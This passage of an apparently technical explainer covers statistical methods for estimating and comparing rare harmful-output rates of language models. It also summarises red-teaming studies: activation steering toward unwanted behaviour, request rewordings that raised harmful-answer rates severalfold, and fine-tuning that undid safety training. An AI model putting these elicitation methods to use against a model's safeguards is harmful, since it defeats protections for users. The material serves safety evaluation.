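| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.8 | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 1.1 to 8.8 |
| 9 | 3.1 to 14.9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 4.7 to 17.1 | 4.8 to 17.1 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson tends to be wider than necessary. This is good advice at a true rate of 3 in 10,000. With 10,000 answers, Clopper–Pearson contains that rate 98.8% of the time, and the other two 96.6%. But Bowyer and colleagues averaged their simulations over rates from 0 to 1, which hides how the intervals perform at very low rates. At a true rate of 1.7 in 100,000, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals from 10,000 answers both contain the true rate only 84% of the time, whereas Clopper–Pearson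 contains it at least 95% of the time at any rate. Clopper–Pearson is therefore safer for claiming that a model's rate lies below some limit.

The uniform prior also noticeably changes the estimated rate when harmful outputs are rare. It has the same effect as adding one harmful and one harmless answer to the sample, which raises the average estimate for the base model from 3 to 4 in 10,000.

### The rule of three

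If n answers contain nothing harmful, the largest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a model that gives no harmful answers in 10,000 could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, which is the base rate in the illustration. (The table has 3.7 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.) If the original GPT-4o's 0% under the coding system prompt is based on 800 answers, its true rate could be as high as 0.37%, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.41%.

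Drug safety researchers have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators require it when a trial has observed no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment does not cause the effect, and advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for it.

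Clopper–Pearson bounds change abruptly when harmful outputs are few. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals to model outputs at two temperature settings. One setting gave no harmful samples and the other gave four, and the bounds jumped as samples came in. In a test of 10,000 answers, going from zero harmful answers to one raises the upper end of the 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.6 per 10,000.

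A clean sample can also help to choose between two specific rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, divides the probability of a clean sample under a higher rate p₁ by its probability under a lower rate p₀:

likelihood ratio = [ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) ]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. If all 520 prompts in the public benchmark AdvBench get clean answers, the ratio for rates of 10 and 5 in 10,000 is 0.77, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean answers are enough to shift the odds tenfold. For the illustration's rates of 9 and 3 in 10,000, a tenfold shift in the odds takes about 3,800 clean answers.

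Kaur also concludes that, in a 520-prompt test comparing a rate with half that rate, finding no harmful answers is stronger evidence than finding one if the higher rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and weaker evidence if it is below. A clean result on a small benchmark therefore gives very little information about rare harms, though it is informative about common ones.

### Comparing 3 harmful answers with 9

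If fine-tuning changed nothing, the chance of seeing a gap of six or more would depend on the rate the two models share, which the tester does not know. At a true rate of 3 in 10,000, their counts would differ by that much in only 2.6% of tests, compared with 11% at a rate of 6 in 10,000.

Conditioning on the total avoids this problem. The two models gave equal numbers of answers, and 12 answers in total were harmful. If the models have the same rate of harmful answers, each harmful answer is equally likely to come from either model, like a fair coin toss, whatever that rate is. The probability of 9 or more heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, or 0.073. Doubling this to include an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.15, so the test does not detect a shift at the usual threshold of 0.05.

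The same step gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates. If the fine-tuned model's rate is r times the base model's, its expected share of the harmful answers is r/(1 + r). The fine-tuned model gave 9 of the 12 harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for that share runs from 0.428 to 0.945, which corresponds to ratios from 0.75 to 17. The observed tripling is therefore compatible with anything from a 25% fall to a 17-fold rise, including no change. Summarizing this result as "no significant difference" would be misleading without the interval.

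Fisher's exact test also conditions on the total and gives almost the same p-value. It guarantees that the false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level. But as *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* explains, small counts allow only a handful of configurations, so the p-value moves in coarse steps and the test rejects less often than it should. If both models had a true rate of 3 in 10,000, Fisher's test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm only about 1% of the time. With five or fewer harmful answers in total, it can't find a significant difference at that level, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06.

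Barnard's test conditions only on the number of answers from each model, which the tester fixed. It takes the largest p-value across all possible shared rates. For 3 against 9, this gives about 0.09. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* says that tests of this type tend to be more powerful than Fisher's, because conditioning on the total number of harmful answers can lose up to 26% of the information.

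A Bayesian comparison draws many pairs of rates from the two beta distributions and counts how often the fine-tuned model's rate is higher. In this example, with uniform priors, it is higher in 95% of pairs, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.86 to 10. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this approach for small samples. They also note that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extremely pessimistic priors, which helps explain why the test is conservative.

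For a planned comparison with a fixed number of answers per model, Barnard's test is the best default. Fisher's test suits a tester who wants a familiar guarantee and can accept missing more real shifts. The Bayesian version is more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model, because it gives the probability of a rise and a range for its size. The tester should choose before seeing the counts, because the same 12 harmful answers can give a p-value of 0.09 with one test and 0.15 with another.

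### How many answers are enough

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a shift of a given size. If the rates in the illustration were the true rates, Fisher's test on 10,000 answers per model would have a power of only about 31%, so that sample was too small to detect the shift reliably.

The sample-size formula follows from two requirements, which Miller sets out for evaluations in general. Let δ be the true difference between the rates and SE the standard error of the measured difference, which is its typical size of random error. To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester declares a shift only when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 SE. To detect a true shift 80% of the time, this threshold must lie at least 0.84 SE below δ. Together these give

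δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · SE

For two rates p₀ and p₁ with n independent answers each, SE² = [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / n. Substituting and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 · [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Each model has to give about 235,000 answers to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000, because the sum in the numerator is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001. The table applies the formula to other pairs of rates.

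| Base rate (per 10,000) | Fine-tuned rate (per 10,000) | Answers per model | Harmful answers expected from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 3 | 4 | 549,000 | 165 and 220 |
| 3 | 6 | 78,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 3 | 9 | 26,000 | 8 and 24 |
| 30 | 90 | 2,600 | 8 and 23 |

For a given ratio between the two models' rates of harmful answers, the number of harmful answers needed hardly depends on how rare they are. Detecting a doubling takes about 24 harmful answers from the base model, and detecting a tripling takes about 8. If the rate is ten times lower, the tester has to collect ten times as many answers to find them. The formula uses the normal approximation, so an exact test needs somewhat more answers than the table lists. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more answers.

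Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reverses the calculation and reports the smallest shift that a test could detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 percentage points, compared with the 0.06-point shift in the illustration. Kaplan also cites a study by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.07% without it. By the formula, about 1,600 independent answers per model would be enough to detect that difference.

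Kaplan's work includes an easy check on the whole procedure, called the *null test*. The tester samples the same model twice and compares the two samples as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any difference the tester finds is noise. Across 40 model configurations, the 95% interval for one set of questions excluded zero twice, which is the number expected by chance.

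### Several answers to the same prompt

Testers often have fewer prompts than they need answers, so they ask each prompt many times. Because per-prompt rates differ, answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The *within-prompt correlation* ρ measures this:

ρ = variance of the per-prompt rates / [ R(1 − R) ]

R is the overall rate. If every prompt has the same per-prompt rate, ρ is zero. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 gets a harmful answer 30% of the time and the rest never do, R is 3 in 10,000 and ρ is 0.30.

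With m answers to each prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the answers were independent, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. This factor is called the design effect. For 100 prompts with 100 answers each and ρ = 0.05, it is 5.95, so the 10,000 answers give about as much precision as 1,700 independent ones. More answers to the same 100 prompts could never raise that equivalent number above 100/0.05 = 2,000. The table shows the equivalent number for 10,000 answers under other arrangements.

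| Prompts | Answers to each | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,900 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,700 | 330 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 160 | 27 |

The effect is large in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each of its 588 passages.

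Finding no harmful outputs can be badly misleading when the prompts are few. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a random set of 100 prompts contains no dangerous one 90% of the time. In that case, asking each prompt 100 times will not reveal the problem. Applying the rule of three to the resulting 10,000 answers would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the harmful output rate. Applying it to the 100 prompts instead gives 3 in 100, a limit that holds for new prompts of the same kind however strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated.

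A practical way to allow for the correlation is to resample whole prompts. With 100 prompts, the tester draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the answers from both models for each prompt drawn. The tester then calculates the shift, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If a question appears in several wordings, they have to be drawn as a group. Kaplan did this with 30 questions in six paraphrases each, using 10,000 resamples.

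This method needs harmful answers from a reasonable number of prompts. If every harmful answer came from one prompt out of 100, 37% of the resamples would omit that prompt and have a rate of zero, and the interval would run from zero to three times the observed rate. If no answers were harmful, every resample would have a rate of zero and the interval would have zero width. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that both this bootstrap and the formula for clustered standard errors understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and that evaluation sets often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the only method that remained accurate with few clusters was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own rate, drawn from a shared beta distribution.

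### Claims about these prompts and claims about new ones

The 1,700 applies to a claim about the whole population from which the prompts were drawn. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of random error. *Prediction noise* arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and *data noise* arises because the tester drew only a sample of the possible questions. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

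If a developer keeps a fixed list of 100 prompts that the model must handle safely, data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts, is irrelevant. All 10,000 answers then count in full toward the sample size, and the interval describes the model's rate on that list alone. An interval for what users will experience has to include both data noise and the variation between answers to the same prompt. A report should state which rate its interval describes, since the same data can give a narrow interval for the list and a very wide one for other prompts. Neither interval covers the variation between fine-tunes with different training seeds. Measuring that requires training more models.

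When suitable prompts are plentiful, as with logged conversations, sampling one answer to each of 10,000 prompts is better for estimating the overall rate than sampling several answers to each of fewer prompts. Repeated answers are useful when prompts are scarce or when the tester wants a rate for each prompt.

### Pairing the two models by prompt

If both models answer the same prompts, the tester can calculate the difference on each prompt and average those differences. A prompt that is unusually dangerous for both models then largely cancels out. Miller writes the gain as

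Var(paired difference) = Var(unpaired difference) − 2 · Cov(x₀, x₁) / n

Here x₀ and x₁ are the two models' per-prompt rates and n is the number of prompts. The more closely the rates rise and fall together, the more precise the estimated difference. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 100 answers each, if the two models' per-prompt rates have a correlation of 0.8 and about the same spread, the 10,000 answers per model measure the difference as precisely as about 5,100 independent answers would, instead of 1,700.

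Repeated answers reduce prediction noise and pairing reduces data noise, so the two work well together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, a difference between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be significant. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points is enough. HumanEval tests ability, with scores around 50%, so the size of this reduction may not carry over to rare harmful outputs.

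With one answer per prompt, the paired comparison reduces to *McNemar's test*, which uses only the prompts on which exactly one model was harmful and tests whether they split evenly between the two models. The strength of the evidence from the illustration's counts of 3 and 9 therefore depends on how many prompts drew a harmful answer from both models.

| Prompts harmful for both | Fine-tuned only | Base only | Exact p | Mid-p |
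|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The mid-p version of the McNemar test counts only half the probability of the observed split, which makes it less conservative than the exact version. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favors the mid-p version and advises against reporting the exact version in any situation.

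If every prompt had the same low rate, the expected number of overlaps among 10,000 prompts would be 0.003, so even one would be very unlikely. Overlaps therefore show that harmful outputs are concentrated on particular prompts. A tester who finds two or three should read those prompts before doing further statistics.

### Giving both models the same random numbers

Two identical models will give different answers to the same prompt simply because they draw different random numbers. *Coupled sampling* removes much of this noise by giving both models the same ones. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, implement it with a standard way of drawing a token, the Gumbel-max method:

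next token = the token i with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ

For every token at every position, the sampler draws a separate random number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. It then picks the token with the largest sum log pᵢ + gᵢ, which selects each token with probability pᵢ. In coupled sampling, both models use the same gᵢ. Each model's answers, taken alone, have the same distribution as before, so the measured rates stay unbiased, but sharing gᵢ changes how often the two models' outputs agree.

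Suppose that a single token decides whether an answer is harmful, with probability p₀ = 0.0003 in the base model and p₁ = 0.0009 in the fine-tuned one, and that all other tokens lose probability in proportion. With shared random numbers, whenever the base model produces the harmful token, the fine-tuned model does too. The fine-tuned model alone produces it in another 6 cases per 10,000. The variance of the difference is then proportional to p₁ − p₀ instead of p₁ + p₀, as it would be with independent sampling, so it halves.

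This also explains why closely related models gain most. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the variance falls by two thirds, which reduces the answers needed per model from 235,000 to about 78,000. For a 10% rise, the variance falls by 95%. A fine-tuned model and its base are often very similar, and they nearly always share a vocabulary, which the method requires.

In tests on multiple-choice questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupled sampling needed 40% fewer samples than independent sampling to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters at the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. Their proofs cover single-token answers, though they also report needing fewer samples on mathematics and programming problems.

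Shared random numbers do less to keep the two models' outcomes aligned in long chat answers, because the models continue from different texts once they choose different tokens. The reduction in sample size is therefore uncertain for rare harmful answers of several hundred tokens, and a tester should measure it in a pilot before planning a smaller test. The tester also needs control over the sampler, which rules out most commercial models unless the provider runs the test.

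*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that couples whole answers. It draws an answer from the base model and, with probability min(1, p₁/p₀), uses it as the fine-tuned model's answer too, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to the complete text. Otherwise it draws a new answer for the fine-tuned model from the part of that model's distribution that exceeds the base model's. This makes the two answers identical as often as possible. An identical pair contributes nothing to the difference between the models, so it doesn't need to be scored. On three training runs of a small Qwen model, the method reduced the combined work of generating and scoring answers by 46–51% at the same precision. The scores in these tests were quality ratings from 1 to 10, not counts of rare harmful outputs.

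With either method, the tester has to analyse the answers as pairs. An analysis that treats them as independent throws the saving away.

### Testing many behaviours

A tester who checks 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if fine-tuning changed nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers two standard corrections for this and applies them to every comparison the tester ran, not just the ones worth reporting.

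*Holm's procedure* keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the shifts before that point are declared real. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false alarms among the shifts declared real. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and declares the shifts with the k smallest p-values real.

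Suppose tests of eight behaviours give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, plus four above 0.1. Under Holm's procedure, only the smallest is significant, because 0.012 exceeds 0.05/7. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the smallest three are. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for behaviours that deserve a larger test, while Holm's procedure suits a public claim that a particular behaviour got worse. With either procedure, the largest of many measured shifts is likely to be an overestimate and needs to be re-estimated on fresh data.

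These corrections make shifts much harder to detect when events are rare. With eight behaviours, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00625, and Fisher's test can't produce one that low with fewer than nine harmful answers, even if all of them come from one model. Testers should therefore name one or two main behaviours in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

When a test finds no harmful outputs, the upper limit on their rate depends on whether it must hold for one behaviour or for all those tested. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) covers cases where many kinds of event have all failed to appear. If 20 behaviours each show no harmful answer in 10,000, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for any one of them. A limit that holds for all 20 together with 95% confidence is −ln(0.05/20)/10,000, or about 6 in 10,000. For model rankings, *Resolution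 Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that many gaps between neighbouring models on two public leaderboards were too small to detect once it accounted for pairing, clustering, multiple comparisons or repeated looks at the data.

### Stopping early

Checking results as they arrive and stopping when the p-value drops below 0.05 increases false alarms, because random variation can push the p-value below 0.05 at any check. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. Testers are tempted to stop early because generating hundreds of thousands of answers is expensive.

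*Testing by betting* lets a tester check for a shift after every answer. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore declare a shift as soon as the wealth reaches 20, or give up at any time, and keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

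In the illustration, the bettor can bet on which model will produce the next harmful answer. If the rates are equal, each model has a probability of one half of producing it. A bettor who expects fine-tuning to triple the rate puts 75% of current wealth on the fine-tuned model and 25% on the base model. The wealth is then multiplied by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 when the harmful answer comes from the fine-tuned model, and halves when it comes from the base model. After 9 harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and 3 from the base model, it is 1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = 4.8, well short of 20. If the true rates are 3 and 9 in 10,000, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about two dozen harmful answers, or roughly 20,000 answers per model. The bettor may change the stakes between bets, but must set them before seeing the next result.

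Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a more flexible version for comparing a model with its later versions. A judge scores every answer between 0 and 1, and a small neural network, trained on the scores so far, sets the next bet. The tester can set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes too small to matter. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to undo their safety training and tested for changes in toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

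The test was this quick because it used the whole distribution of toxicity scores, and the fine-tuning had shifted many answers slightly. It would be much slower for a change confined to 6 answers in 10,000, since most samples would contain no evidence of it. A shift in average scores also doesn't prove that the worst answers have become more common, so the tester still has to count those separately.

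## Estimating rates too low for plain sampling

Every method so far involves generating answers and counting the harmful ones, so rarer harm requires more answers. Distinguishing 1 in a million from 2 in a million would take about 23.5 million answers per model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) pose the general problem of estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when random sampling would almost never produce such an output. If that probability is far below 1/n, plain sampling with n samples nearly always gives an estimate of zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

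Most solutions sample from a second model in which the harmful answers are common, then use those samples to estimate the rate in the model of interest. These methods generally need both models' token probabilities, which are easy to get for open-weight models but usually available only to the developer for commercial ones.

### Importance sampling

Call the model to be measured the *target* and the second model the *proposal*. For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the target gives answer x, and u(x) the probability that the proposal does. As before, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The target's per-prompt rate is the sum of p(x) · h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by u(x) changes nothing:

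q = Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ u(x) · [ p(x) / u(x) ] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, in which each harmful answer counts as p(x)/u(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the answer's *weight*. The tester therefore draws n answers from the proposal, judges them, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / u(xᵢ)

Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer, with a probability of 0.0003 in the target and 0.03 in the proposal. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal contains it about 30 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.01, so the estimate is 30 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.0003. Plain sampling from the target would need about 100,000 answers to produce 30 harmful ones.

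The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true rate. If the proposal produces an answer 100 times as often as the target does, the weight makes each occurrence count a hundredth as much. The estimate stays unbiased with any proposal that can produce every harmful answer the target can. Top-p and top-k sampling can break that condition by giving some answers a probability of zero, so the proposal should run without cut-offs. The probabilities in the weights must also be calculated at the temperatures the tester uses to measure the target and sample the proposal. Calculating p(x) takes little compute, because the target processes the finished answer once instead of writing it token by token.

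The best possible proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the true rate, so a single answer would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the true rate, but practical proposals should try to approximate it. A proposal that produces many harmful answers is of little use if they are kinds the target rarely produces.

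### Long answers and unstable weights

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product too:

p(x) / u(x) = Π p(token t | earlier tokens) / u(token t | earlier tokens)

Small differences in probability at each token multiply. If the target gives each token of a 300-token answer 2% less probability than the proposal does, the weight is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. If it gives each token 2% more, the weight is about 380. With long answers, most weights can be tiny and a few enormous, so the estimate can depend on whether the sample includes one of the enormous ones.

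In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient under conditions that often hold in practice. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/u(x)) over answers drawn from the target. One of their examples uses coin tosses, which can stand in for tokens. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and the proposal is a fair coin. Each toss adds about 0.02 to D, so the formula gives roughly 7 samples for sequences of 100 tosses, 24,000 for 500 tosses and 560 million for 1,000.

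Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the number of samples needed to estimate a rare event's rate is roughly exp(D), where D is the divergence between the distribution of the target's *harmful* answers and the proposal. The proposal therefore doesn't have to resemble the target on other answers. If the proposal is the target itself, exp(D) equals 1/q, where q is the rate of harmful answers. For a rate of 3 in 10,000, that is about 3,300 samples, and a different proposal helps only if it needs fewer.

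The usual check on the weights is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = ( Σ weight )² / Σ weight²

The effective sample size of the harmful answers is the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as informative. Thirty harmful answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 30. If 29 have a weight of 0.01 and one has a weight of 1, it falls to 1.7, and the estimate depends mostly on one answer. The measure is sensitive to large weights because it squares them. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects it to the chi-squared divergence, which is different from D. D averages the logarithms of the weights, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that this dampens the influence of rare, large weights.

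A high effective sample size is little evidence that an estimate is reliable, though a low one is a clear sign of trouble. The formula only includes answers the tester has drawn, so it can miss the most dangerous problem, which is a large weight on an answer that has not been drawn yet. Chatterjee and Diaconis criticize using the sample variance to judge convergence for the same reason.

### A deliberately unsafe proposal

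Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, instead of a single greedy one. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose for every model they tested, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, when the order reversed. Because this sampling took over three million answers per model, they turned to importance sampling.

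Their proposal is a modified version of the target model. As the model generates an answer, they shift its activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) by an adjustable amount in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. A larger shift produces harmful answers more often, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights more variable. They use two further adjustments to limit this variability.

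The first is *mixing*. At each token, the proposal averages the unsafe model's probabilities with the target's:

u_mix(token) = (1 − α) · u(token) + α · p(token)

The mixture's probability for any token is at least α times the target's, so no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. With α = 0.5, a single token can at most double the weight. These factors multiply across tokens, so a long answer can still have a large weight.

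The second is *switching*, where the unsafe model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. After the switch, both probabilities in the ratio come from the target, so every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. If the switch comes after token 10, the weight of a 500-token answer depends on only ten ratios. This makes long answers manageable if the opening largely decides whether the model refuses.

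That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues choose them with the *cross-entropy method*. They generate a pilot set of answers to 10% of the requests, using random settings, and keep the harmful ones with their weights. For each candidate setting φ, they then calculate

loss(φ) = −(1/k) · Σ weight(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ) · log u_φ(xᵢ)

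and take the setting with the lowest loss. In words, they look for the proposal that gives the highest probability to the harmful answers that the target itself would give. Testing a candidate requires no new answers, only one pass over the existing ones. The chosen setting then serves for all the requests.

With this proposal, estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with plain estimates from 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for two less dramatic faults, sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions. The gain was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

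However, the plain estimates are a weak reference for low rates. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answers in the plain sample, so the comparison did not cover the rates that only importance sampling can estimate. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, the figure for Phi-4 on a request about belittling someone because of their gender. Such an estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the proposal never produced the harmful answers that Phi-4 is most likely to give.

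Their finding that rewording a request can greatly change its rate of harmful answers is better supported, because they checked it by plain sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimated rate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Phi-4, the estimated rate for the gender request rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when the wording changed.

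The method covers only single-turn answers from models without a separate reasoning stage. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to reasoning models, where the weight must also include the reasoning. Unstable weights would be a much bigger problem there, since a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens.

### Sampling from the target alone

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the target, without a proposal. Their method generates many answers to one prompt in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies answers in small, high-risk groups and drops some from crowded, low-risk ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

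Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look like refusals and two look like compliance, each with a weight of 0.01. The method might run 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation then has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 in the refusal group and 0.02/50 = 0.0004 in the compliance group. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out harmful. Poor sorting makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Liu and colleagues sort early fragments by the model's internal activations and later ones by a harmfulness score, because the first few words of an answer rarely look harmful.

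They compared this with the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each method. The last column shows how many harmful answers 1,024 plain samples would contain on average.

| Request about | Rate by 10,000 plain samples | Importance sampling | Its effective sample size | Weighted ensemble | Harmful answers in 1,024 plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 5.9 | 2.23% | 27 |
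| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 4.7 | 3.19% | 39 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 1.0 | 0.31% | 2.6 |

The weighted ensemble came closer each time, but judging by the last column, neither method seems to have been worth using at these rates. An effective sample size of 5.9 is poor when simple counting would give 27 harmful answers.

The other test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, where the chance of a toxic continuation was about 1 in 80,000. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would find nothing in 84% of runs. The best version of the weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Importance sampling's estimates had a standard deviation more than twice their average, and slightly larger than plain sampling's would be, even though only 11% of its 40 runs returned zero and its effective sample size of 747 looked excellent. Repeating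 the whole estimate with different random seeds is therefore a better check than the effective sample size of one run.

Sampling from the target also helps when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues tuned both methods for a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered it and reused the samples. The error of importance sampling grew from 3% to 58% because its proposal had concentrated on answers that met the old definition. The best version of the weighted ensemble stayed within about 3% after each change. Anyone who revises the judge's instructions partway through a project should therefore also rebuild the importance sampling proposal.

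A related method needs only text access, so it can work on closed models. Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe answers, generate similar prompts, and repeat with a higher threshold. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the prompts in the fourth set meet the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the method requires a severity score that rises gradually, such as answer length, because a judge that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" provides no intermediate thresholds.

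### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Testing these methods requires cases where the probability is already known. To get them, Wu and Hilton fed random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, to three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice, with probabilities from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They calculated reference values from 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to about 65,000.

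Since the models always took the top token, the only randomness was in the input. Importance sampling searched for inputs that favour the chosen token and reweighted them. *Activation extrapolation* instead fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and used its tail to estimate the probability of the rare event. One version splits each activation into two parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can work when no one can find an input that triggers the event.

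Their measure of error was the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance-sampling methods often returned. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by fitting a correction to each method's outputs.

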